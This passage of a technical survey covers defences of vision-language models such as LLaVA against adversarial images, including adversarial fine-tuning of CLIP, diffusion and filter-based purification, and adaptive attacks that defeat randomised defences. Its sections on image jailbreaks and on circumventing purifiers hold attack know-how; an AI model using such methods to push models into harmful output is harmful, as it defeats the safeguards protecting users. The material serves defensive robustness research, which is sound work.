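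They then put each encoder into LLaVA and attacked the complete model. These are the CIDEr scores for captions of photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
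| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

FARE did better than TeCoA at the same training budget in every column of the table, but even the best encoder lost about 60 percent of its clean score under attack at 4/255. FARE's advantage was smaller on some other tasks, and TeCoA did slightly better on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures. When both were trained and attacked at 4/255, TeCoA scored 31.7 percent and FARE scored 30.5 percent.

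Targeted attacks did much worse than untargeted ones. Against the original LLaVA, they had produced each of the six chosen sentences for every picture. With either encoder trained at 4/255, they never succeeded at attack budgets of 2/255 or 4/255. With the encoders trained at 2/255, they succeeded in 2 to 3 percent of cases at 4/255. The answer could still be wrong when a targeted attack failed. For a picture of two horses in the snow, the TeCoA version under attack described a black dog and the FARE version a single horse.

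The related-work survey in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes several later methods that combine the two ideas. PMG-AFT keeps an adversarial classification loss and holds the new model's predictions close to the original CLIP's. AdvFLYP trains on image-text pairs from the web and matches both features and predictions. The paper's own method, TRAG, sets each image's limit on feature drift based on how the original text encoder responds.

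### Training at web scale

Fine-tuning is meant to repair an encoder that has already learned fragile features, using a comparatively small set of images. Wang and colleagues suspected that this makes the encoder overfit to ImageNet, so they trained a CLIP-type model on adversarial images from the beginning. They used DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion image-text pairs.

Their loss is CLIP's own matching loss with an attack inside it. PGD alters the pictures in a batch so that they match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to find the right ones anyway. The text encoder was trained beforehand on clean data and stayed frozen. To save computing, most of the training used small pictures and short attacks:

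| Stage | Picture width (pixels) | PGD steps | Budget | Pictures processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The total of 5.76 billion is more than 2,000 times the number of images FARE processed in its two passes over ImageNet. The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI processors.

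Wang and colleagues then added a second layer of defence during visual instruction tuning, the stage in which LLaVA learns to answer questions about pictures. PGD alters each picture to make the model mispredict the next word of the correct answer, and training raises the probability of that word despite the alteration. They trained one model at 4/255 and another at 8/255. The same training collapsed with an ordinary CLIP encoder, which suggests that the second layer depends on the first.

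Their COCO caption scores, measured on a different random sample from Schlarmann and colleagues', were as follows:

| Model | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA with FARE, trained at 4/255 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 |
| Adversarial pre-training only | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 |
| With adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 |
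| With adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 |

Pre-training accounts for most of the improvement. The second layer raised three of the four scores under attack by 3 to 5 points, but tuning at 8/255 lowered the score under attack at 4/255 from 100.1 to 95.4. The second layer also lowered scores on clean images by 3.5 to 11.5 points. It helped more with question answering, where tuning at 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 41.1 to 52.4 percent.

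Wang and colleagues report little to no loss in clean performance, but their comparison can't establish this. Their encoder is a larger network (a ViT-H/14, against the ViT-L/14 in the other models), takes higher-resolution pictures than the TeCoA and FARE encoders, and was trained on different data. They didn't test an identical encoder trained on clean pictures, which might have scored well above 120.1. Some of the lead over FARE may likewise come from size and data rather than adversarial pre-training. These differences can't easily explain all of the lead, though, because accuracy under attack at 4/255 on the car-model dataset was 88.0 percent, against 12.7 for FARE. The method also has weak spots, such as EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, where it scored 5.0 percent under attack against FARE's 11.1.

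Other groups can reuse such an encoder once someone has paid for it. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, took existing classifiers that had been through adversarial pre-training on web data, followed by robust fine-tuning on ImageNet. They first checked whether these classifiers' features were compatible with CLIP's. For this they fitted a single matrix W to minimise

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|\phi_{c}(x_i)-W\phi_{r}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

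where φ_c is CLIP's encoder, φ_r the robust one and B the number of pictures in a batch. They then attacked the combination at 1/255. The large encoders kept their robustness after the translation. Smaller ones, which had seen adversarial images only from ImageNet, dropped below 60 percent robust accuracy on every dataset tested.

FARE's encoder is trained to match CLIP's features, so it can replace CLIP in a LLaVA that is already trained. These encoders don't match CLIP's features, so Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's language side to work with them. With the largest encoder, LLaVA scored 76.6 on COCO captioning under attack at 4/255, compared with 35.1 for FARE in the same test. On clean images, it scored somewhat lower than FARE, at 110.4 against 117.3. The loss was larger on TextVQA, which requires reading text in the picture, where clean accuracy was 24.3 percent, against 33.4 for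 FARE and 44.1 for the original CLIP. One possible cause is the encoders' final training on ImageNet, whose class labels rarely require reading.

### Training through a language model

TeCoA and FARE judge an encoder by its features, although a user of LLaVA sees only the words. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, trained the encoder on the words instead. They adapted direct preference optimisation, a method that developers use to make language models favour the answers people prefer. It needs pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and AdPO gets them from the model itself. PGD first alters a picture to push its features away from the original ones. The model then describes both versions. Its description of the clean picture, y_w, is the preferred answer, and its description of the altered one, y_l, is the rejected answer. The first part of the loss is

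$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{adv}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{adv}})}\right)$$

π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the same for a frozen copy, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the good description of the clean picture becomes more likely and the bad description of the altered picture becomes less likely.

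This teaches the model what to avoid when it sees an altered picture, but not what it should answer, so a second part of the loss raises the probability of y_w given the altered picture. Training changes only the image encoder's weights. Liu and colleagues trained the encoder in a small model, whose language part has 450 million parameters, then moved it into larger ones. They report that it preserves more of the performance on unaltered pictures than seven earlier methods, including FARE and PMG-AFT. They also tested the approach on Qwen2.5-VL, which doesn't use CLIP's encoder.

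That last test matters because many newer models no longer share a frozen encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues note that FARE could be adapted to these models by running it on the encoder of the finished answering model. The frozen copy in the loss would then come from that model's own encoder instead of CLIP's.

### The text encoder

None of this protects CLIP against changes to the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE's idea to the text encoder with a method called LEAF. They trained the encoder to give a sentence with one altered character nearly the same features as the original.

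PGD doesn't work on text because a letter can't be changed by a small fraction. LEAF's attack tries a space at 50 random positions in the sentence and keeps the position that does the most damage. It then tries 50 random characters in that position and keeps the most damaging one. Attacking a batch of 128 sentences took about 3 seconds, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of an earlier attack, and the resulting robustness was almost the same.

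On AG-News, a set of news items to sort by topic, accuracy under a one-character attack rose from 44.5 to 63.3 percent. During training, the attack had to avoid creating new English words, because an encoder trained to ignore a change from one real word to another learns to ignore differences in meaning. Clean accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 74.7 to 65.5 percent without this rule, but only slightly with it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that only models with both encoders hardened were robust to both kinds of attack. LLaVA does not benefit directly from LEAF, because its language model reads the user's question without using CLIP's text encoder.

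### Why clean accuracy falls

The linear model from the first section helps explain the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. An attacker can shift the model's score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of each weight.

Suppose that two clues separate pictures of dogs from pictures of trains. The first is spread over 10,000 colour values, each 0.005 higher in dog pictures. The second is in 100 values, each 0.5 higher. With weights of 1, either clue raises the score of a dog picture by 50, so they are equally useful on clean pictures. An attacker who can change each value by up to 4/255 can shift the first clue's total by 157, but the second's by only 1.6. Adversarial training will therefore make the model drop the first clue. A real encoder is far more complicated, but it too may have to give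 up useful information that is spread thinly over many pixels.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, give recent figures for three of the fine-tuning methods. They used a small version of CLIP (ViT-B/32), ten-step PGD and 12 datasets, and report these average accuracies in percent:

| Encoder | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
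| TeCoA | 43.15 | 26.40 | 4.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| PMG-AFT | 45.66 | 30.67 | 5.63 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| FARE | 54.41 | 22.83 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

One entry behind these averages looks like a copying error. TeCoA's accuracy at 1/255 on Flowers102, a set of flower pictures, is listed as 2.49 percent, the same figure as for the aircraft dataset. Xing and colleagues measured 21.94 percent on Flowers102. With that number, TeCoA's average would be about 28.0 instead of 26.40.

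FARE lowered clean accuracy by 12 points here and raised accuracy on adversarial images at 1/255 by 19, while TeCoA lowered the first by 23 points and raised the second by 23. If every error counts the same, FARE's encoder has a higher overall accuracy than the original only when more than 38 percent of incoming pictures are adversarial. For TeCoA the break-even point is about 50 percent. Few services face attacks on that scale, so for most of them these encoders are worthwhile only if an error chosen by an attacker does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

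Better training changes the calculation a good deal. In Schlarmann and colleagues' larger encoder, trained on ImageNet at 2/255 and attacked at the same strength, FARE lowered average accuracy over 13 datasets from 73.1 to 67.0 percent on clean images and raised it from zero to 43.1 percent on attacked ones. At those rates, FARE improves overall accuracy if more than about 12 percent of images are attacked.

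### Beyond the training budget

The way the encoders were trained likely explains the sharp fall between 1/255 and 4/255 in the *ReACT-CLIP* results. Apart from the flower entry, their clean scores and their scores at 1/255 on each dataset are within 0.2 points of those reported by Xing and colleagues, so the checkpoints (the saved weights) are probably the same. Xing and colleagues trained theirs on TinyImageNet with two-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. If the checkpoints are the same, an attack at 4/255 is four times as large as any used in training.

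A larger training budget helps only a little under otherwise similar conditions. Xing and colleagues also trained versions at 4/255 and attacked both kinds at 4/255, with averages over 16 datasets:

| Method | Clean, trained at 1/255 | Clean, trained at 4/255 | Attacked, trained at 1/255 | Attacked, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.25 | 35.57 | 6.51 | 10.03 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30 | 37.58 | 7.03 | 10.70 |
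| FARE | 51.02 | 46.17 | 1.50 | 3.67 |

Each method lost about five points of clean accuracy and gained two to four under attack. Yet Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE encoder, also trained at 4/255, scored 32.4 percent at that attack budget. The datasets overlap only partly, but a difference this large must come mainly from other parts of the training setup. Schlarmann and colleagues used a larger encoder, a longer training attack and full-sized ImageNet pictures. TinyImageNet has only 100,000 pictures, each 64 pixels wide. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) blames the gap between the two datasets for another method's poor results when its original settings are carried over to ImageNet.

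A method's name is therefore not enough to identify a defence. Mao and colleagues originally trained TeCoA with two PGD steps at 1/255 for ten epochs, or passes through the data. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* trained it with ten steps for two epochs, which Schlarmann and colleagues had found to work better. The 0.87 percent for FARE in the *ReACT-CLIP* results is a fair score for one small, briefly trained encoder, but a poor indication of how well the method can perform.

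Stronger encoders also become less robust when an attack exceeds the budget they were trained at. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with six chosen sentences at 16/255. TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255 had blocked it completely at 4/255, but at 16/255 it succeeded in 26.7 percent of cases against TeCoA and 65.0 percent against FARE. Their own model, with adversarial tuning at 8/255, held it to 3.3 percent. TeCoA's lower rate may not make it the better defence than FARE, because a model that makes little use of the image is also hard to steer through it. Under the same attack at 4/255, captions from the TeCoA model scored 65.2 on CIDEr, compared with 80.4 for the FARE model.

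Jailbreaks are a partial exception. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA gave harmful output for 13 of 40 requests with an unaltered picture, 15 at 16/255 and 16 at 32/255. The number rose clearly only at 64/255, to 23, compared with 36 for the original encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, because they used one existing attack and better ones were likely to follow. A robust encoder can remove the attacker's advantage from perturbing the picture, but it doesn't make the language model refuse harmful requests, as the 13 harmful outputs with unaltered pictures show.

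### A defence stored in the weights

Adversarial training changes the model's weights but not its architecture, and the deployed model has no added step that cleans the picture or corrects the features. An attacker who runs ordinary PGD on the new weights is therefore computing gradients through the defence. This makes a white-box attack defence-aware without any special design, provided that it uses the model's own weights.

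Schlarmann and colleagues' experiments show how much depends on that condition. They altered COCO pictures at a budget of 4/255 to fool LLaVA with its original encoder, then gave the same pictures to LLaVA with FARE's encoder. It scored 105.3, about what it gets on clean pictures. When they attacked the FARE version directly at the same budget, it scored 40.9. The first score comes from a defence-unaware attack and would badly overstate FARE's robustness if reported as a measure of it.

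The same distinction means that numbers in a single published table can measure different things. In the *ReACT-CLIP* comparison, the matching figures indicate that the trained encoders were tested against attacks on their own weights, while the test-time defences listed beside them were tested on images made without taking the defence into account.

An attack designed with the defence in mind can still be weak. Its strength also depends on the number of steps, as the weak 500-step attack on LLaVA showed, and on numerical precision. Schlarmann and colleagues first ran their untargeted attacks at half precision, which is fast, and then used single precision, which is slower but stronger, on the images where those attacks had failed. For classification, they used two 100-step attacks with different losses, so that one could find adversarial images the other missed.

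Ten-step PGD, as in the *ReACT-CLIP* table, is a much lighter test, and it resembles the attacks that the encoders learned to resist. The table's figures for TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE are upper bounds, as all such figures are, and a longer attack could lower them. Evaluators of these encoders don't have to design a new attack for each defence, because the attack that works on the original model also runs on the hardened one. They still have to check that it has enough steps, a suitable loss and enough restarts.

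## Cleaning the image before the model reads it

Input purification means processing a picture before the model receives it, to remove or disrupt any adversarial perturbation. If g is the cleaning step and f the model, the defended system computes f(g(x)) for a picture x instead of f(x). The model's weights stay the same, so one cleaning step can serve many models, including ones that would be too expensive to retrain. But most cleaning methods process every picture, whether or not an attacker has altered it, so they can remove detail from ordinary pictures too.

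The simplest methods coarsen or blur the picture, or move it by a few pixels. More elaborate ones have a generative model redraw it. One recent method cleans the encoder's features instead of the pixels.

### Rounding and smoothing

The crudest cleaning step rounds each colour value to a coarser scale. Suppose it keeps only multiples of 32 and an attacker has raised a value by 4. In seven cases out of eight, the value still rounds to the same number and the change disappears. In the eighth, it rounds to the next multiple and the change grows from 4 to 32, so the average change is still 4. Rounding would therefore give almost no protection in the linear model from the first section, where the attack works by adding up thousands of small changes.

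Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average over its neighbourhood. If the perturbation raises or lowers each pixel independently by ε, averaging over nine pixels typically shrinks it to a third of ε. Evenly coloured areas keep their colour, but edges become softer. JPEG compression also acts mainly on fine detail, because it describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and stores the finest patterns only roughly. Total variation minimisation finds a picture close to the original in which neighbouring pixels differ as little as possible.

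In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) compared several such methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a version of LLaVA with a seven-billion-parameter language model. They made adversarial images by attacking the undefended model with APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and then cleaned the images. At a budget of 4/255, the attack lowered the CIDEr score on COCO captions from 115.13 to 14.95. Rounding raised it to 36.61, total variation minimisation to 81.70, and frequency compression, a relative of JPEG, to 91.84. At 16/255, rounding raised the score only from 2.66 to 2.85.

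### Why three pixels matter more than fourteen

LLaVA's encoder cuts a picture into square patches 14 pixels wide and applies the same weights to each. A patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, and each number the first layer produces is a weighted sum of them. As in the linear model, an attacker raises this sum most by giving every change the same sign as its weight.

Now shift the whole picture sideways, so that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other. No pixel value changes, but many values meet a different weight. The perturbation's contribution to the sum goes from

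$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{588}|w_i| \qquad\text{to}\qquad \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{588} w_i\,\mathrm{sign}\big(w_{s(i)}\big)$$

where s(i) is the place within a patch that the value now at place i occupied before the shift. A shift of fourteen pixels moves every value to the same place in the next patch. Then s(i) = i, and the two sums are equal. After a shift of three pixels the signs no longer match up. If the weights are equal in size and their signs unrelated, the typical sum drops from 588 units to √588, or about 24. Real weights vary more smoothly across a patch, so less cancels, and attacks exploit far more than the first layer. Still, the arithmetic predicts that shifts by whole patches should do little and most other shifts a good deal.

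Chen and colleagues found this pattern. In one example, shifting an attacked picture by three pixels restored the correct answer to a question about it, but shifting it by fourteen pixels did not. The size of the shift alone can't explain this, since the larger shift was the one that failed. They then tested a range of shifts on TextVQA's text-reading questions, using LLaVA and two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B. Most shifts weakened the attack substantially, but accuracy dipped at one and two patch widths on all three models. Accuracy on clean pictures changed comparatively little.

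### SmoothShift

SmoothShift combines the two ideas. For each picture, it selects at random one of three smoothing filters and one of three geometric changes: a shift with wraparound, a rotation or a change of scale. The strength of each is random too. One of the filters replaces every colour value with the average of nearby values that differ from it by no more than a threshold τ:

$$S(u)_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in N(i)}\mathbf 1\big[|u_j-u_i|\le\tau\big]\,u_j}{\sum_{j\in N(i)}\mathbf 1\big[|u_j-u_i|\le\tau\big]}$$

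Here N(i) is the small square of pixels around pixel i. If pixel i has the value 100, its neighbours are 97, 99, 103 and 180, and τ is 10, the filter leaves out the 180 and returns 99.75. This smooths out small differences, including most of what a perturbation adds, and keeps the strong edge next to the 180. The other two filters also average less across edges. SmoothShift needs no extra neural network or model run.

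These are the results on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with CIDEr scores for COCO and accuracy in percent for TextVQA. BaRT is an older defence that applies randomly chosen transformations.

| Cleaning step | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked at 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.13 | 14.95 | 48.61 | 10.92 |
| Rounding | 116.02 | 36.61 | 48.04 | 16.30 |
| BaRT | 114.05 | 50.85 | 44.45 | 23.30 |
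| Total variation minimisation | 114.48 | 81.70 | 46.32 | 33.60 |
| Frequency compression | 115.35 | 91.84 | 35.69 | 28.96 |
| SmoothShift, smoothing only | 114.84 | 65.30 | 47.94 | 29.22 |
| SmoothShift, geometry only | 114.66 | 93.95 | 46.77 | 40.38 |
| SmoothShift | 114.25 | 101.94 | 45.78 | 42.42 |

Most of the improvement comes from the geometric change, which on its own beats every simple method in the table. Smoothing adds 8 points on COCO and 2 on TextVQA.

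The gains carry over to newer models whose encoders are not copies of CLIP's. On Qwen3.5-4B, the attack cut TextVQA accuracy from 71.10 to 4.36 percent, and SmoothShift raised it to 56.16. On VQAv2, which asks more general questions, the attack cut accuracy from 80.44 to 14.58 percent, and SmoothShift raised it to 73.56. InternVL3.5-4B recovered more of its TextVQA accuracy, rising from 18.28 percent under attack to 67.20 with SmoothShift, compared with 76.47 on clean images. Larger perturbations weakened the defence without defeating it, as LLaVA's COCO score with SmoothShift fell from 83.47 at 16/255 to 61.88 at 32/255.

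Cleaning harms text reading most, because letters are made of thin strokes that smoothing and rescaling blur. On clean pictures, SmoothShift lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 0.69 points on VQAv2 and 2.83 on TextVQA. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell by 1.37 and 4.22 points, respectively. Frequency compression lowered Qwen3.5-4B's clean TextVQA accuracy much further, from 71.10 to 54.91 percent. By these figures, SmoothShift raises Qwen3.5-4B's overall text-reading accuracy when more than about 7.5 percent of incoming pictures are adversarial, provided the attackers ignore the defence.

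That caveat applies to every SmoothShift figure above, because Chen and colleagues computed the adversarial images on the undefended models. SmoothShift's 101.94 is therefore comparable with FARE's 105.3 on images made against the original LLaVA, not with FARE's 40.9 under direct attack. On this kind of test, a random filter and a small shift do about as well as adversarial training.

### Attacking SmoothShift directly

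An attacker who knows about SmoothShift can account for it when computing an adversarial image. Chen and colleagues held the other settings fixed and made adversarial images against one particular shift. These images were generally most effective when the defence used that same shift. A defender who picks a new random shift for each image therefore keeps the attacker from knowing which shift to target.

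Attackers usually get around a randomised defence by averaging over its randomness, as Athalye and colleagues did against random resizing. In their second test, on TextVQA, Chen and colleagues drew several random versions of SmoothShift at each step of the attack and followed the gradient of the average loss. They used exact gradients where the filters had them and an approximation for the hard threshold in similarity averaging. The attack partly defeated the defence. Accuracy fell below the level in the table but stayed above the undefended model's 14.88 percent at 2/255 and 10.92 percent at 4/255.

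Drawing more random versions per step generally lowered accuracy further, so by the doubling check described earlier, the lowest accuracy an attack could reach is still unknown. SmoothShift's robustness against an informed attacker is therefore below the defence-unaware figures, and an attack using more compute might bring it closer to that of no defence.

### Redrawing the picture with a diffusion model

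A diffusion model is a neural network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. For training, a program mixes ordinary pictures with random noise in varying amounts, and the network learns to predict the noise. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such a model for cleaning. It first adds noise to the incoming picture x:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

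Here η is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps t grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise, which redraws the picture. Because the model was trained on ordinary pictures, it tends to fill in what such pictures contain, so the attacker's pattern should not reappear.

DiffPure normally uses 100 of the 1,000 noising steps that would turn a picture into pure noise. On the noise schedule in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), ᾱ is then about 0.90. The noise typically shifts a colour value by about 43 levels out of 255, about five times the maximum of 8 levels available to an attacker with a budget of 8/255.

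The purifier has to add enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that the subject of the picture starts to disappear. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, using a fast version of DiffPure and an attack that took the purifier into account. Going from 100 to 150 noising steps raised robust accuracy from 42.16 to 49.02 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 92.38 to 87.89 percent. The right setting depends on how much harm an attack would do.

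### Re-testing diffusion purification

DiffPure and GDMP, a related method that steers the redrawing towards the incoming picture, first appeared to be very robust. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, re-tested both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They computed the exact gradient of purifier and classifier together, and averaged it over several random runs of the purifier at every step. Robust accuracy in percent was:

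| Test | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Originally claimed | 70.64 | 90.10 |
| Exact gradients, 20 steps, 1 random run per step | 69.04 | 53.13 |
| Exact gradients, 20 steps, 10 random runs per step | 55.96 | 40.97 |
| Exact gradients, 200 steps, 20 random runs per step | 48.93 | not reported |

The first tests went wrong partly because of memory limits. To compute a gradient, a computer normally stores the intermediate results of every calculation. DiffPure runs a large network up to a hundred times per picture, which produces too many results to fit in memory. Its tests instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs them by solving an equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but in practice the solver's errors make the gradient inaccurate. GDMP's tests left the purifier out of the gradient calculation.

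Lee and Kim avoided the memory problem by computing gradients through a shortened purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. In their tests, DiffPure kept 74.38 percent accuracy when the attack used adjoint gradients, but 46.84 percent when it used gradients from the shortened purifier. GDMP's accuracy fell from 75.59 to 24.06 percent. Liu and colleagues stored only some of the intermediate results and recalculated the others when needed, which takes longer but gives exact gradients.

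The other main fault was too little averaging. The purifier draws new noise each time, so the gradient from a single run fits noise that won't recur. Either fault alone was enough to hide most of DiffPure's weakness. DiffPure still scored 69.04 percent, close to the original claim, when the attack used exact gradients but only one run per step. In Lee and Kim's test, it scored 74.38 percent when the attack averaged over runs but used inaccurate gradients.

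The standard testing software also contributed. DiffPure's designers had used AutoAttack, a widely used package that combines several attacks. Liu and colleagues found that its version for randomised defences accepted an adversarial picture as soon as the model misclassified it once, even though the model might classify it correctly on the next random run. When they changed the software to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the most damaging one, DiffPure's score dropped from 62.11 to 56.25 percent.

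A proper test takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues used exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 random runs per step, which meant running the denoising network 400,000 times for each picture. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 45.83 percent. Doubling the random runs gave 45.64 percent and doubling the steps gave 46.16 percent, so this attack had levelled off. The computation grows quickly with picture size. Liu and colleagues needed about a week on eight graphics cards to attack 1,024 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

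### What robustness remained

Accuracy of about 46 to 49 percent is much higher than the undefended classifier's zero. But in Li and colleagues' comparison, the best adversarially trained classifier scored 70.72 percent at the same budget, while the fast version of DiffPure scored about 42. Purification doesn't depend on guessing the type of attack in advance, and DiffPure did better against attacks that the classifier hadn't trained on. When the budget limited the overall size of the perturbation instead of the largest change to any value, DiffPure scored about 61 percent and the trained classifier 28.98.

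The noise that DiffPure adds would, on its own, leave an attack largely intact, although the usual explanation for DiffPure's robustness is that this noise drowns the perturbation. The noise does drown the perturbation at any single colour value, but the attack's small changes add up over the whole picture, while most of the noise cancels. In the linear model with equal weights, a perturbation of 8 levels in each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values contributes 8 × 3,072 = 24,576 units to the score. Noise of 43 levels contributes only about 43 × √3,072, or 2,400.

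Liu and colleagues found evidence for a different explanation by giving the attacker the purifier's random numbers in advance. They tested a purifier closely related to DiffPure, whose accuracy was 47.27 percent under the ordinary white-box attack. Accuracy fell to 45.41 percent when the attacker knew the noise added to the picture, 35.25 percent when it knew the random numbers used during denoising, and 16.80 percent when it knew both. Well over half of the robustness therefore came from unpredictability, and the purifier was weak at removing perturbations.

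Real attackers rarely know those numbers. Kerckhoffs' principle also allows a defender to keep fresh random numbers secret, so this part of the robustness is legitimate, though it depends on the attacker being unable to average over enough runs. Two groups tried to strengthen the removal itself by training the diffusion model on adversarial pictures. Liu and colleagues' version raised DiffPure from 48.93 to 55.76 percent in their 200-step test, and Li and colleagues' gained about 5 points.

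### Purifiers for vision-language models

DiffCAP, a 2025 method that adapts diffusion purification to vision-language models, chooses a noise level for each picture. It adds noise in small amounts and compares the encoder's features before and after each addition. An adversarial picture's features change a lot at first, because noise easily disrupts the finely tuned perturbation. Once two successive versions have nearly the same features, DiffCAP stops adding noise and uses a diffusion model to clean the result.

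*CoDefend* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of detail. It fine-tunes InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions, on pairs of attacked and clean pictures, with an instruction to remove the adversarial noise. A language model also adds a protective phrase to the user's question.

CoDefend preserves unattacked pictures much better than DiffPure. Zhu and colleagues rated LLaVA-1.5's captions of these pictures with a CLIP-based similarity score, which was 95.13 without cleaning, 91.12 with CoDefend and 79.48 with DiffPure. CoDefend's results against attacks are more mixed. They trained the purifier on pictures from one attack and tested it on that attack and three others. On the attack used in training, it raised the accuracy of the answering model BLIP-2 from 23.14 to 64.46 percent, compared with 52.89 percent for DiffPure. On one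 unfamiliar attack, BLIP-2's accuracy rose only from 37.09 to 39.07 percent. The protective phrase lowered the accuracy of BLIP, BLIP-2's predecessor, on all three unfamiliar attacks, in one case from 88.98 to 82.68 percent.

CoDefend and DiffPure both reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to zero wherever Zhu and colleagues measured it. This is little evidence of how well they would work against attackers who adapt, because the images came from existing attacks that didn't account for either purifier. A targeted attack needs an exact outcome, and almost any change to the finished image can prevent that outcome.

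### Pictures that elicit harmful answers

A model usually captions the clean picture correctly, so purification can restore the right caption after an attack. But it can't prevent harmful answers that the model gives without any perturbation, as LLaVA did for some harmful requests. Noise left in the picture after cleaning can also make harmful answers more likely.

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested MiniGPT-4 with 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. They counted an answer as harmful if an automatic classifier gave it a toxicity score above 0.5. With a clean picture, the model gave harmful answers to 34.8 percent of the prompts. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to the picture raised this to 44.1 percent. Adversarial pictures raised it to 53.6 percent with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and to 67.2 percent with a limit of 64/255.

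They then ran DiffPure with only 50 noising steps. The rate fell to 45.0 percent for the weaker attack and 44.5 percent for the stronger one, almost exactly the rate for Gaussian noise. Pixel measurements fitted this result. The difference between the purified picture and the clean original had nearly the bell-curve distribution of Gaussian noise, whereas the adversarial perturbation did not. The diffusion model had turned a chosen pattern into something like random noise, to which the vision-language model was also vulnerable.

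Their defence, DiffPure-VLM, therefore adds a second part. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones, adding Gaussian noise to most of the pictures. The tuning took about three hours on one graphics card. These are the percentages of prompts that drew a harmful answer, with the attack at 32/255:

| Model | Clean picture, before tuning | Clean picture, tuned | Attacked, tuned | Attacked and purified, tuned |
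|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5 | 29.9 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.7 | 43.6 | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8 | 16.0 | 53.7 | 13.6 |

Tuning lowers the rate of harmful answers on clean pictures, and purification brings the rate on attacked pictures back to about that level. Neither is enough alone, since the tuned models without a purifier still gave harmful answers to more than half of the prompts under attack. Even with both, LLaVA did so for 43.9 percent. After tuning, scores on a general test of usefulness fell by 3.7 points for InternVL2 and 2.7 for LLaVA, but did not fall for MiniGPT-4. Wang and colleagues applied the purifier to finished adversarial pictures, so an attack that includes the diffusion model could do better, as it did on small-image classifiers.

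### Cleaning features instead of pixels

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, argue for cleaning an image's features rather than its pixels. They found that even an advanced diffusion model could barely distinguish attacked pictures from clean ones by their pixels, while CLIP's features separated the two much better. CLIPure therefore runs the attacked picture through the encoder, then adjusts the features until they look more like those of an ordinary photograph.

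One variant judges this with a diffusion model that generates CLIP features. The other, CLIPure-Cos, needs no generative model, which makes it at least hundreds of times faster than earlier purifiers. It moves the picture's features in small steps towards those of the caption "a photo of a.", which leaves out the class name. CLIP then picks the closest class caption as usual.

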